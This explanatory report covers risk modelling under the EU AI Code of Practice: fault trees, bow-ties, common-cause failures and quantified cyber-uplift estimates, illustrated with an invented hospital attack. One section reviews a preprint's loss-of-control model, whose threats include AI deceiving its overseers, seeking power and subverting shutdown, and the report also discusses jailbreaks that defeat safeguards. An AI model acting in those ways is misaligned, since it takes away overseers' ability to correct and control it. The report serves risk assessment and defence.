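# State-of-the-art risk modelling under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

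## What the Code requires and what a risk model is

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that build general-purpose AI models, models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as one way for these companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Of its three chapters, only Safety and Security ("the Code" from here on) deals with the dangers of the most advanced models. Signatories promise, among other things, to carry out "systemic risk modelling" with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".

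Risk modelling means working out in advance how a harm could come about. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have done this for half a century with methods their industries accept. There is no settled method for AI models, and the Code does not name one.

### Which companies the duty falls on

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the companies and people who build on the model or use it. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps),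 and the Commission can also designate models itself. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The experts who chaired the drafting had 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement, which precedes the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code. The statement also cites estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

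The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter alone. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that a company with no systemic-risk model may also sign that chapter, so being listed does not prove that a company has to model risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta said it would not sign. The Act still applies to non-signatories, which have to show compliance in some other way. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future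 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Whatever else a signatory finds, it has to assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, which covers help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

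### From identifying a risk to reporting it

Suppose a group with little technical skill uses a model to attack a hospital's computer network. The Code requires signatories to take a risk of this kind through six stages.

The process begins with identification (Measure 2.1). The signatory lists risks that could stem from its model, starting from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole). It considers the nature and sources of each risk and keeps those that are systemic. It then adds the four specified risks, regardless of the result. The hospital attack falls under one of these, cyber offence, whose description in the Code includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The case is relevant because every such group could get the same help at the same time, whereas one attack on one hospital would hardly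 count as systemic.

Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and at an appropriate level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise, so even "A group attacks a hospital with the model's help" would probably qualify.

Modelling proper comes under Measure 3.3, which is very short. It has three requirements:

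1. signatories use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods;
2. they build on the scenarios from Measure 2.2;
3. they take into account at least the information they gathered while identifying and analysing the risk.

The last item is broad, because analysis under the Code includes searches of incident data, expert interviews, tests of the model (which the Code calls model evaluations) and monitoring after release. A diagram of hospital attacks that doesn't account for the model's results in cyber tests would therefore fall short of the requirement.

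Measure 3.4 also requires signatories to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and it may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples run from the single word "critical" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The estimation methods must again be at least state of the art. The Code treats modelling and estimation as separate steps, so a signatory could trace in detail how an attack on a hospital unfolds and then simply rate it "unlikely".

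Next the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may also include risk estimates in the tiers. It must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability or safeguards that people bypass. The decision must take the results of the risk analysis into account, but the tiers can be defined by capability alone. Much of the later disagreement about method stems from this arrangement.

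Finally, the signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report on the model and its systemic risks. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes the results of the risk modelling, gives the estimates with a justification, and sets out the signatory's assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The report need not include the risk model itself. Under Measure 10.1, the signatory keeps a record of why it chose a particular state-of-the-art method and gives it to the AI Office on request.

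In practice the stages overlap. The Code allows this within the analysis, and also allows stages to be repeated. CSET reads it to mean that risk modelling and testing should inform each other.

### Four definitions

The Code's glossary defines *systemic risk modelling* as a "structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. People often call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The definition goes beyond a bare scenario by including structure and pathways, where pathways are the ordered causal steps that lead to a harm. How far these two elements legally bind a signatory is a separate question.

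The Code's glossary defines *best practice* as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk at a given time. *State of the art* is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". So if every large AI company agreed on one way to model risks, that method would become best practice, but the state of the art would still lie beyond it. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) concludes that scientific discussion among a wider body of experts, including scholars and civil society, has to establish the state of the art. That reading is sensible, but the glossary does not specify who decides.

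*Appropriate* means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It is a looser standard than the state of the art, because a signatory can meet it through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Scenarios need only be appropriate, but model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation must be at least state of the art. The Future Society (2026), summarising the memo by Eder and colleagues, points out that the state of the art is the only one of the Code's moving standards, which also include best practice, that the Code expressly requires for some of its most central methods. However, in one of the Code's recitals (its introductory principles), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art anyway, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

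### One attack, told twice

Here is how a company might describe the hospital case in prose:

> The model could help a group with little technical skill attack a hospital. Such groups have rarely managed this alone. With the model's guidance, they might get into the network and disrupt clinical systems, which could delay treatment and endanger patients. The model's safeguards make this less likely, and hospitals have their own defences. We consider the risk moderate.

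Every sentence in it is plausible, but a reviewer who thinks the risk is high cannot tell which claim to dispute. The company might believe that few groups would try, that the model would refuse, or that hospitals would recover quickly. "Moderate" is compatible with any of these beliefs, and each would need different evidence. An account like this is a narrative in the sense used here because its steps, dependencies and assumptions are not stated separately, so a reviewer cannot check them.

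The same story in steps looks like this.

| Step | What has to happen | Assumption | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A group decides to attack a hospital and turns to the model | Enough such groups exist, and they can get access | Incident records, reports on criminal groups |
| 2 | The model gives usable help | Refusals and filters stop casual attempts but not all persistent ones | Tests in which evaluators try to get round the safeguards |
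| 3 | The group gets into the network | The help makes up for the skill the group lacks | Trials that compare novices with and without the model |
| 4 | It disables clinical systems before staff notice | The hospital has ordinary monitoring | Security surveys, past intrusions |
| 5 | The outage lasts long enough to affect care | Restoring systems from backups takes days | Recovery times in past outages |
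| 6 | Patients come to harm | Nearby hospitals cannot take every urgent case | Health data from past outages |

The *hazard*, or source of potential harm, is the model's ability to give competent help with an intrusion to people who could not manage one alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk that lead to harm only through their interaction with attackers and the weak points of real systems. The six steps together form the *pathway*. A *barrier* is anything that stops the pathway or limits the resulting harm. The barriers here are the model's refusals at step 2 and the hospital's access controls at step 3, monitoring at step 4 and backups at step 5. The signatory controls little beyond step 2 and the part of step 1 covered by its rules on who may use the model.

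Each step has a *probability*, which is the chance that it happens given that the earlier ones have. *Severity* measures the harm at the end: how many patients are hurt, how badly, and how much money is lost. The AI Act defines risk in terms of these two quantities. Criminals also attack hospitals without AI, so the risk that stems from the model is the difference it makes. Analysts call the gain that an attacker gets from access to the model *uplift*. In the table, uplift affects step 3 most directly, but a model could also increase the number of groups that try, or speed them up at step 4.

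Laying out the steps lets a reviewer check whether one is missing. Some groups may collect a ransom just by threatening to disable systems, for example, which would need a separate branch. The reviewer can also check whether the evidence fits the step it supports. A good score on a set of hacking exercises is evidence about step 3 but not about backups. The steps also show where one may depend on another. A model that is good at getting people into a network is probably good at helping them stay hidden there, so steps 3 and 4 may well succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models are built on the assumption that no such links exist. They also report that workshop participants wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that someone notices when the assumption goes out of date. If hospitals across Europe improved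 their backups, for example, a reader of the table would know which row to change.

The table could still be wrong, and in six places instead of one. Its tidy layout may also make a guess look more reliable than it is. Participants in the same workshop doubted that finer detail is worth having while the data are so thin. The second version has a narrower benefit, which is that a critic can say which row is wrong and the company can respond.

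### No agreed method

The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, and Jackson and colleagues published their account of it in September 2026. They state that there is no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. This is their own judgement, not the result of a vote by the participants, and they cite the memo by Eder and colleagues for it in the introduction. The two papers share several authors, so they are hardly independent sources. According to the memo, the question remains open partly because neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures are state of the art, or how to decide between competing claims.

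The discussion supports the same conclusion more directly on the narrower matter of structure. Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables that influence one another, with a probability for each influence) and other formats are available, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which of them suits which kind of AI risk. This finding is worth taking seriously because they have methods of their own to promote. Their paper compares two quantitative proposals, and some of them helped to write both.

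Despite this disagreement, the paper describes a general consensus that, for many questions, a risk model should break the causal sequence from hazard to harm into parts. It also describes an emerging view that the field will need several models side by side. The paper's scope is narrower than the Code's, since it leaves out harmful manipulation and covers only part of loss of control.

Five answers to the question of method compete. Put as their supporters might put them, they are:

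- Safety engineering already has good ways to draw pathways and barriers, such as fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams, and signatories should adapt them to AI.
- A pathway can guide decisions only once its steps have probabilities and its harm has a size, with the uncertainty in both carried through to the result.
- Chains of events miss too much, so analysts should use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how people and software control a system as well as in failures of its parts.
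- Where data are scarce the rigour has to come from the procedure, with selected experts working through hazards and scenarios in a workshop under a fixed protocol meant to limit bias.
- Formal risk models are premature, and companies do better with expert narrative, capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

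## Causal pathways, fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams

Engineers began drawing accidents as diagrams in the 1960s. A first reason to do the same with AI models is that the Code defines risk modelling as a structured process aimed at specifying pathways. A signatory that sets out each step from its model to the harm meets this definition. It may not need numbers, since Measure 3.4 accepts qualitative estimates of the risk.

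Like the hospital table, a diagram lets a critic dispute one step without rejecting the rest. It also shows the barriers, so a route to the harm that has none stands out. Jackson and colleagues want numbers eventually, but they think that building the model helps even before anyone has estimated them, because the work reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks in the attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) begins with the same diagrams but argues that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs.

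### Pathway flowcharts

The simplest technique is a flowchart. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, first identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk. For cyber offence these are a model with offensive cyber capabilities, a cyber attack, and damage such as compromised critical infrastructure. Chin then picks an example scenario and draws the steps in between, along with other conditions that contribute to the harm. An analyst can use the chart to decide where to put safety measures, either upstream to reduce what the model can do, or downstream to strengthen cyber defences or limit the damage from a successful attack. For the hospital attack, the chart would run from a group's decision to attack to the injury of patients.

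Chin does this for six risks, and the charts vary in quality. For geopolitical risk, Chin writes under "event" that any event could trigger it, which gives a reviewer nothing to check. Chin acknowledges that the chart for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction. The six risks do not include harmful manipulation, which every signatory has to assess. Chin also points out that each chart covers only one scenario and has no probabilities or severities.

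A chart like this fits the Code's definition of modelling, but it has only a weak claim to being at the forefront of research. One reason is that when two arrows meet at a box, the reader can't tell whether both causes are necessary or either is enough.

### Fault trees

Fault trees remove that ambiguity. Bell Laboratories introduced them in 1962 and Boeing later formalised them, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a paper that tests language models on fault trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the classic manual, *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

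The analyst starts a fault tree with the *top event*, the failure to be avoided, and works backwards through its causes. Causes join at AND gates, where all of them must occur, or at OR gates, where any one is enough. The tree ends at *basic events*, which *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) defines as events that are not the effect of other events in the model, so the analyst chooses where to stop.

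Here is a small tree for the hospital case:

- Top event: attackers disable clinical systems (AND)
  - They get usable help from the model (AND)
    - The model fails to refuse
    - The filter on its output misses the answer
  - They get into the network (OR)
    - A staff member falls for a fake email
    - A server lacks a security update
  - Monitoring does not catch them in time

Next the analyst looks for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. This tree has two. The refusal, the filter and the monitoring all fail in both, but the attackers get in through the email in one and through the server in the other. Better monitoring would interrupt both routes, while training staff to spot fake emails would interrupt only one. The analyst can work this out without estimating any probabilities. Touzet and colleagues suggest using cut sets to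 decide which routes to quantify and fix first.

Suppose a reviewer points out that criminals can buy a stolen password. They don't need the model for that, so the tree gains a cut set consisting of two events, the purchase and monitoring that misses the intruders. Even if the signatory perfected the model's refusals, this route would be unaffected. The tree was missing this route, but the risk from it exists without the model and so doesn't count as uplift.

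Probabilities are simple to combine if the events are independent. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies them; at an OR gate, the analyst works out the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtracts it from 1. If the email works 20% of the time and the server is vulnerable 15% of the time, the attackers have a way in 1 − (0.8 × 0.85) = 32% of the time. (Adding the two would give 35%, which double-counts the cases where both occur.) *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* notes that the answer depends heavily on the figures for the basic events. The analyst has to get those figures from outside the tree.

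At least one AI company already works backwards in a similar way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of a company that first identifies catastrophic outcomes and then maps "the potential causal pathways that could produce them". The company considers a risk only if the pathway includes at least one threat scenario that it can define and could simulate.

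### Working forwards from a part or an event

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from one part of a system. The analyst asks how the part could fail, why, what would follow, and what could prevent it. For example, the output filter could miss an attack script that the user requests in harmless-looking pieces, because it checks each answer separately. The group would then have a working tool. One remedy is to check the whole conversation. An extended version, FMECA, ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

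FMEA forces the analyst to go through every part, but it normally considers one failure at a time. It can therefore miss harm that requires two failures together, such as a gap in the filter and a model that fails to refuse. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that analysts cannot build a fault tree by combining FMEAs. According to the handbook, which was written for NASA, the agency came to rely on FMEA after a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. NASA then avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

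An *event tree* also runs forwards, but it starts from something that has already gone wrong. The analyst asks in order whether each safeguard works, and the tree branches on each answer. Suppose attackers have disabled the clinical systems. If staff can restore them from backups before care suffers, the result is a brief disruption. If the backups fail but nearby hospitals can take the urgent cases, patients face delays. If both safeguards fail, some patients come to harm. With made-up chances of 70% for the backups and 80% for the nearby hospitals, brief disruption has a probability of 0.7, delays 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and harm 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

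The tree fixes the order of events in advance, but a real attacker might destroy the backups first. Jackson and colleagues make the related criticism that most current risk models represent one likely attack against an assumed defence, even though attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes during the attack.

### Joining the two in a bow-tie

A *bow-tie* joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right through a central event, which is the top event of the fault tree and the starting point of the event tree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that nuclear analysts combine the two kinds of tree in this way. The bow-tie also shows the barriers that prevent the central event, on the left, and those that limit its consequences, on the right.

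If the central event of the bow-tie is that attackers disable clinical systems, the left side has the model's refusals, the output filter, and the hospital's access controls and monitoring. The right side has backups and help from nearby hospitals. Only the refusals and the output filter belong to the signatory. The choice of central event affects how large the signatory's share looks. If the central event were "attackers get usable help from the model", all the hospital's measures would move to the right, and the signatory would appear to be responsible for most of the prevention.

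People also use bow-ties without gates or numbers. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), for example, used them to interview developers of AI agents. Each developer put a risk they had tried to reduce in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and then named the controls they had applied. The interviewers asked what difficulties and trade-offs each preventive control had involved. This version is easy to learn, but it does not distinguish causes that must combine from causes that are enough on their own.

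### The hospital case in numbers

The figures below are invented, and only the arithmetic matters. An attack counts as successful if it affects patient care.

| | Without the model | With the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get into the network | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| They disable clinical systems before staff notice | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The outage lasts long enough to affect care | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.024 | 0.0675 |
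| Successes expected from 40 attempts a year | 0.96 | 2.7 |

Each of the first three rows gives the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded, so the analyst can multiply them to get 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. The third probability rises in this example because the model might help attackers find and destroy the backups.

With the model's help, no step becomes more than 1.5 times as likely, but the expected number of successes almost triples. A company that tested the steps separately might describe each increase as modest and miss the combined effect.

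Reviewers can test their own assumptions in the table. A reviewer who thinks that novices would get into the network only 35% of the time, even with help, can put 0.35 in the first row, which lowers the yearly figure from 2.7 to 2.1. Another might expect the model's help to draw in more groups. If that raised the number of attempts from 40 to 60, the yearly figure would be about 4. The table does not show how far off the inputs could be, which is why analysts doing a serious quantification use ranges instead of single figures.

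### When barriers fail together

Multiplying probabilities estimated in isolation for each step or barrier gives the wrong result if the steps or barriers are not independent. Suppose that a model's refusals and its output filter each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. But a single jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, might defeat both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Both could then fail together in more than 1% of cases.

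A simple way to include it is the beta factor model, which the NRC describes in a handbook for its risk analysts. It splits each barrier's failure probability *Q* into an independent part and a shared part:

*Q* = (1 − *β*)*Q* + *βQ*

Here *β* is the fraction of failures that have a common cause. If it is a tenth, the independent part is 0.09 and the shared part is 0.01. Both barriers fail if the common cause occurs, or if each happens to fail by itself:

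0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09) = 0.0181

If a common cause accounts for only a tenth of each barrier's failures (*β* = 0.1), the joint failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. If it accounts for half, the rate is about 5.3%, and the second barrier adds far less protection than one would expect from the diagram. The value of *β* for real AI safeguards has to be measured. It could plausibly be high for a filter that runs on the same underlying model as the refusals.

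The NRC considers the beta factor model useful where data on shared failures are limited or a simpler approach is appropriate. For its own plant models, it uses a more detailed method, with parameters that analysts calculate from records of past failures. To find components that might fail together, nuclear analysts look for shared operating conditions, environments, designs, manufacturers or maintenance. This approach carries over fairly well to AI safeguards, where analysts can ask whether the same people test both barriers and whether the developer trained both on the same examples of misuse.

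Even deliberately different designs may share a weakness. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed both in pumps driven by electric motors and in pumps driven by turbines. The NRC nevertheless advises its analysts to treat shared parts of this kind as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly, because there is so little data. AI risk models face the same difficulty with much less data. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be linked, and that extra parameters for those links can introduce more uncertainty than they remove.

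### A bow-tie for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been through peer review, applies a fully numerical bow-tie to loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats on the left:

- an AI that repeatedly improves itself;
- an AI that seeks power and accumulates resources;
- an AI that deceives its overseers about its goals;
- values that people can no longer correct;
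- the subversion of shutdown mechanisms;
- malicious use by people.

Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, each with its own chance of failure. The calculation multiplies these probabilities along each path and adds the six results. Repeating it 1,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges gives a median probability of 12.8%, with 90% of results between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The inputs are much weaker than this narrow range suggests. The figures come from books, papers, surveys and online forums, not from questioning experts under a fixed protocol, and they often had to be inferred. For example, the 60% chance that "sandboxing" (confining an AI to an isolated environment) fails rests largely on a forum's account of informal games in which one person tried to talk another into letting an imaginary AI out. The appendix admits that this source does not state the range used,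 and it makes similar admissions about many other entries.

The calculation also treats the barriers as independent and the threats as mutually exclusive, although an AI might well deceive its overseers to avoid being shut down. The range of results is narrow because the simulation draws each input separately, so high and low values mostly cancel out. The formula gives about 4% when every threat and preventive barrier is at the favourable end of its input range, and about 30% when all are at the unfavourable end.

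The right side also has a problem. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale *if* control is lost, and presents this as a sign that mitigation would work in most scenarios. However, its formula has already multiplied each consequence by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the values add up to about 14, which is off the scale because the formula sums the severities of six consequences. The low score therefore does not support the reassuring interpretation.

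The 12.8% figure deserves little weight. But the preprint lists its threats, barriers and formulas, so readers can find these faults by checking the calculations. The best argument for explicit pathways is that they allow this kind of checking, even when the pathways are poor.

### Failures that are hard to name or separate

Critics object that trees suit machines whose failures engineers already know. Jackson and colleagues note that classical methods assume analysts can identify most failures in advance. A language model, however, operates in open-ended settings, reaches its answers in ways nobody can fully trace, and can be wrong without appearing so. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that for the most advanced AI nobody can even list all the relevant events.

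Another problem, as Touzet and colleagues explain, is that developers don't assemble a model from components with known functions, so an analyst has no list of parts to work through. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety is a property of a whole system. On that view, adding up the failure probabilities of components misses accidents caused by interactions between them.

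Defenders of trees can answer that, when people misuse a model, most of the events in the tree happen outside the model. Stolen passwords, unpatched servers and missing backups are familiar failures, and the model changes how likely they are to occur together. Chin treats biological weapons in this way, on the grounds that there were no credible claims by September 2025 that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to them. That could change, but a new route can be added to the tree as another branch.

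The technique has also developed since the 1960s. Stamatelatos and colleagues cover shared causes, human error and dynamic fault trees, in which the order of events matters. They handle feedback by cutting the loop so that it fits into a tree, which does less to defend the method. They also claim that fault trees and related methods have repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed. This claim comes from the foreword to a manual that promotes the method, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of people working with and without trees would be.

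The defence is convincing for the hospital attack, where specialists can name most of the steps and disagree mainly about their likelihood, but less so for loss of control. Chin recommends traditional techniques for risks that unfold linearly, and system-theoretic analysis for those that involve feedback and interaction, such as a gradual loss of control. Chin classes sudden loss of control as linear, but the chart for it starts from an existing superintelligent AI and omits how the AI came to have goals that its developers did not intend.

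## Putting probabilities on each pathway

A bow-tie diagram of the hospital attack shows where a filter would act, but not whether the filter is good enough. In our invented figures, groups make 40 attempts a year, and the model's help raises the number of successful attacks from 0.96 to 2.7, an increase of 1.74. Suppose the signatory has decided to accept at most one extra attack a year. A filter that denies help to a quarter of the groups leaves about 1.3 extra attacks, which is too many, while one that denies it to half leaves 0.87. The diagram is the same for both filters, and a company that only rates the risk "moderate" can't tell them apart either.

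The main reason to treat quantified models as the state of the art is that they help companies estimate how far their safeguards reduce risk. AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and require safeguards once it crosses them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that a company cannot know how well those safeguards work if it never measures the risk. Estimating likelihood and severity also lets companies compare different kinds of risk on one scale, such as frequent small frauds and a rare attack on a power grid.

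Numerical estimates are also useful because evidence can show them to be wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the model has to be revised. Quantified models also go further than the threshold policies companies use now, so there is a fair case that they go beyond best practice, as the Code's definition of the state of the art requires. However, the Code accepts qualitative estimates, so that case has to rest on the quality of the method.

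### Six steps from a scenario to a range of losses

The two papers come from largely the same team, led by the organisation SaferAI. In their method, analysts first choose which scenarios to model. They combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in cyber offence. They keep those that are common in past incidents and those where AI is likely to help most, and drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems.

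In the second step they build a risk model for each scenario from four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Estimating the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes helps distinguish AI that draws in new criminals from AI that lets existing ones work faster. The analysts then split each attempt into stages, and experts estimate the chance that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous one did. Murray and colleagues warn against splitting too finely, because experts who estimate narrow sub-steps may each have a different attack in mind. The combined figure may then not match any attack that someone would carry out.

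The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI. For cyber-attacks, the analysts base it on incident data, case studies and reports by police and security firms, and a specialist reviews every figure. To test the review, they gave one specialist 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three, which shows that he could spot planted errors. The test was useful, but it involved only one person and did not show that the other nine figures were right.

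Next, the analysts choose risk indicators, which in practice are scores on standard tests of AI systems. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score. The difference from the baseline is the uplift.

Finally, they turn the estimates into probability distributions. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. For a probability, the analysts fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs from 0 to 1. For a quantity such as the number of attempts they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m*, a maximum *b* and this mean:

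*μ* = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If the curve for yearly attempts runs from 20 to 120 and peaks at 40, the mean is (20 + 4 × 40 + 120) / 6 = 50. The mean is higher than the peak because the curve extends further above 40 than below it.

Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. It then repeats this many times. Three draws for the hospital case might look like this, again with invented figures:

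| Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.04 | €2 million | €2.4 million |
| 50 | 0.07 | €5 million | €17.5 million |
| 90 | 0.12 | €10 million | €108 million |

The median is €17.5 million, but the mean is about €43 million because one bad draw pulls it up. A company that reported only one of these figures would mislead readers.

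The spread reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the inputs and leaves out year-to-year chance. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost €10 billion. The simulation records this as an expected loss of €100 million, never as a loss of €10 billion. Its results can therefore support the statement "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds €1 billion", but estimating how likely actual losses are to exceed €1 billion next year would take further work. Murray and colleagues concede that the method probably underestimates the total where a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they want such events modelled separately. This is a serious gap because extreme events are a large part of the systemic risk the Code is meant to address.

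### Nine models of cyber-attacks

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios. They graded attackers on a scale from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states) and took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims.

| Attackers | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Email fraud |
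| OC2 | The same | Data theft with bought passwords |
| OC2 | The same | Phishing and password-stealing software |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding services with traffic |
| OC3 | Small firms of this kind | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms of this kind | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage |

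The ransomware scenarios come closest to the hospital case because hospitals belong to the group with money or valuable data. Harm is measured in US dollars throughout, so a patient's injury counts only through its cost.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they used none. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used for the scores. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed to the increase, with attacks becoming more frequent, more effective and more costly. Among the 14 aims, uplift was greatest for getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage.

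The team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference, so some uplift was almost guaranteed, and finding it in seven of the nine scenarios is less informative than it sounds. The two scenarios without uplift are arguably more interesting. The mix of factors is also more informative than the number of scenarios with uplift, because the way the team selected scenarios did not determine that mix in advance.

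The estimates also rely on few human experts. Nine experts estimated uplift for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, the team used a language model playing five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as attackers or damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times smaller. In practice, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was larger than the model's, with the largest gap exceeding a factor of ten. The team accepts that the totals based on the language model may be systematically too low.

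The human experts' estimates varied widely, far more for quantities than for probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the assumed ability of the AI system. The distribution of total risk was so skewed that at least three quarters of the results fell below the mean. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. A signatory that adopted the method today could hardly base its risk acceptance decision on those numbers alone.

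It would also have to extend the risk models. These assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or modified a downloadable model. The Model Report required by the Code must also include the risk with safeguards in place, which calls for a second set of estimates.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has three steps, and each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, so it averages 0.4. If the three chances vary independently, the mean chance that all three steps succeed is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. But if the chances are always all 0.2 or all 0.6, the chance that all three steps succeed is 0.2³ = 0.008 half the time and 0.6³ = 0.216 the other half, and the mean is 0.112. That is 75% higher, although the average for each step is the same. With six such steps, the mean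 would be nearly six times as high as if the chances varied independently.

In an AI-assisted attack, most steps depend on the ability of the same model, so success at one step is likely to make success at the others more probable. A risk model that treats the steps as independent will usually understate the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

The six-step method deals with part of this. The estimates for all steps depend on benchmark scores, so a more capable system raises them together. Drawing all values from one expert at a time also helps. If the 0.2s come from a sceptical expert and the 0.6s from a worried one, averaging their answers for each step before multiplying gives 0.064. Multiplying each expert's answers separately and then averaging the results gives 0.112, the correct average of what the two experts believe about the whole attack.

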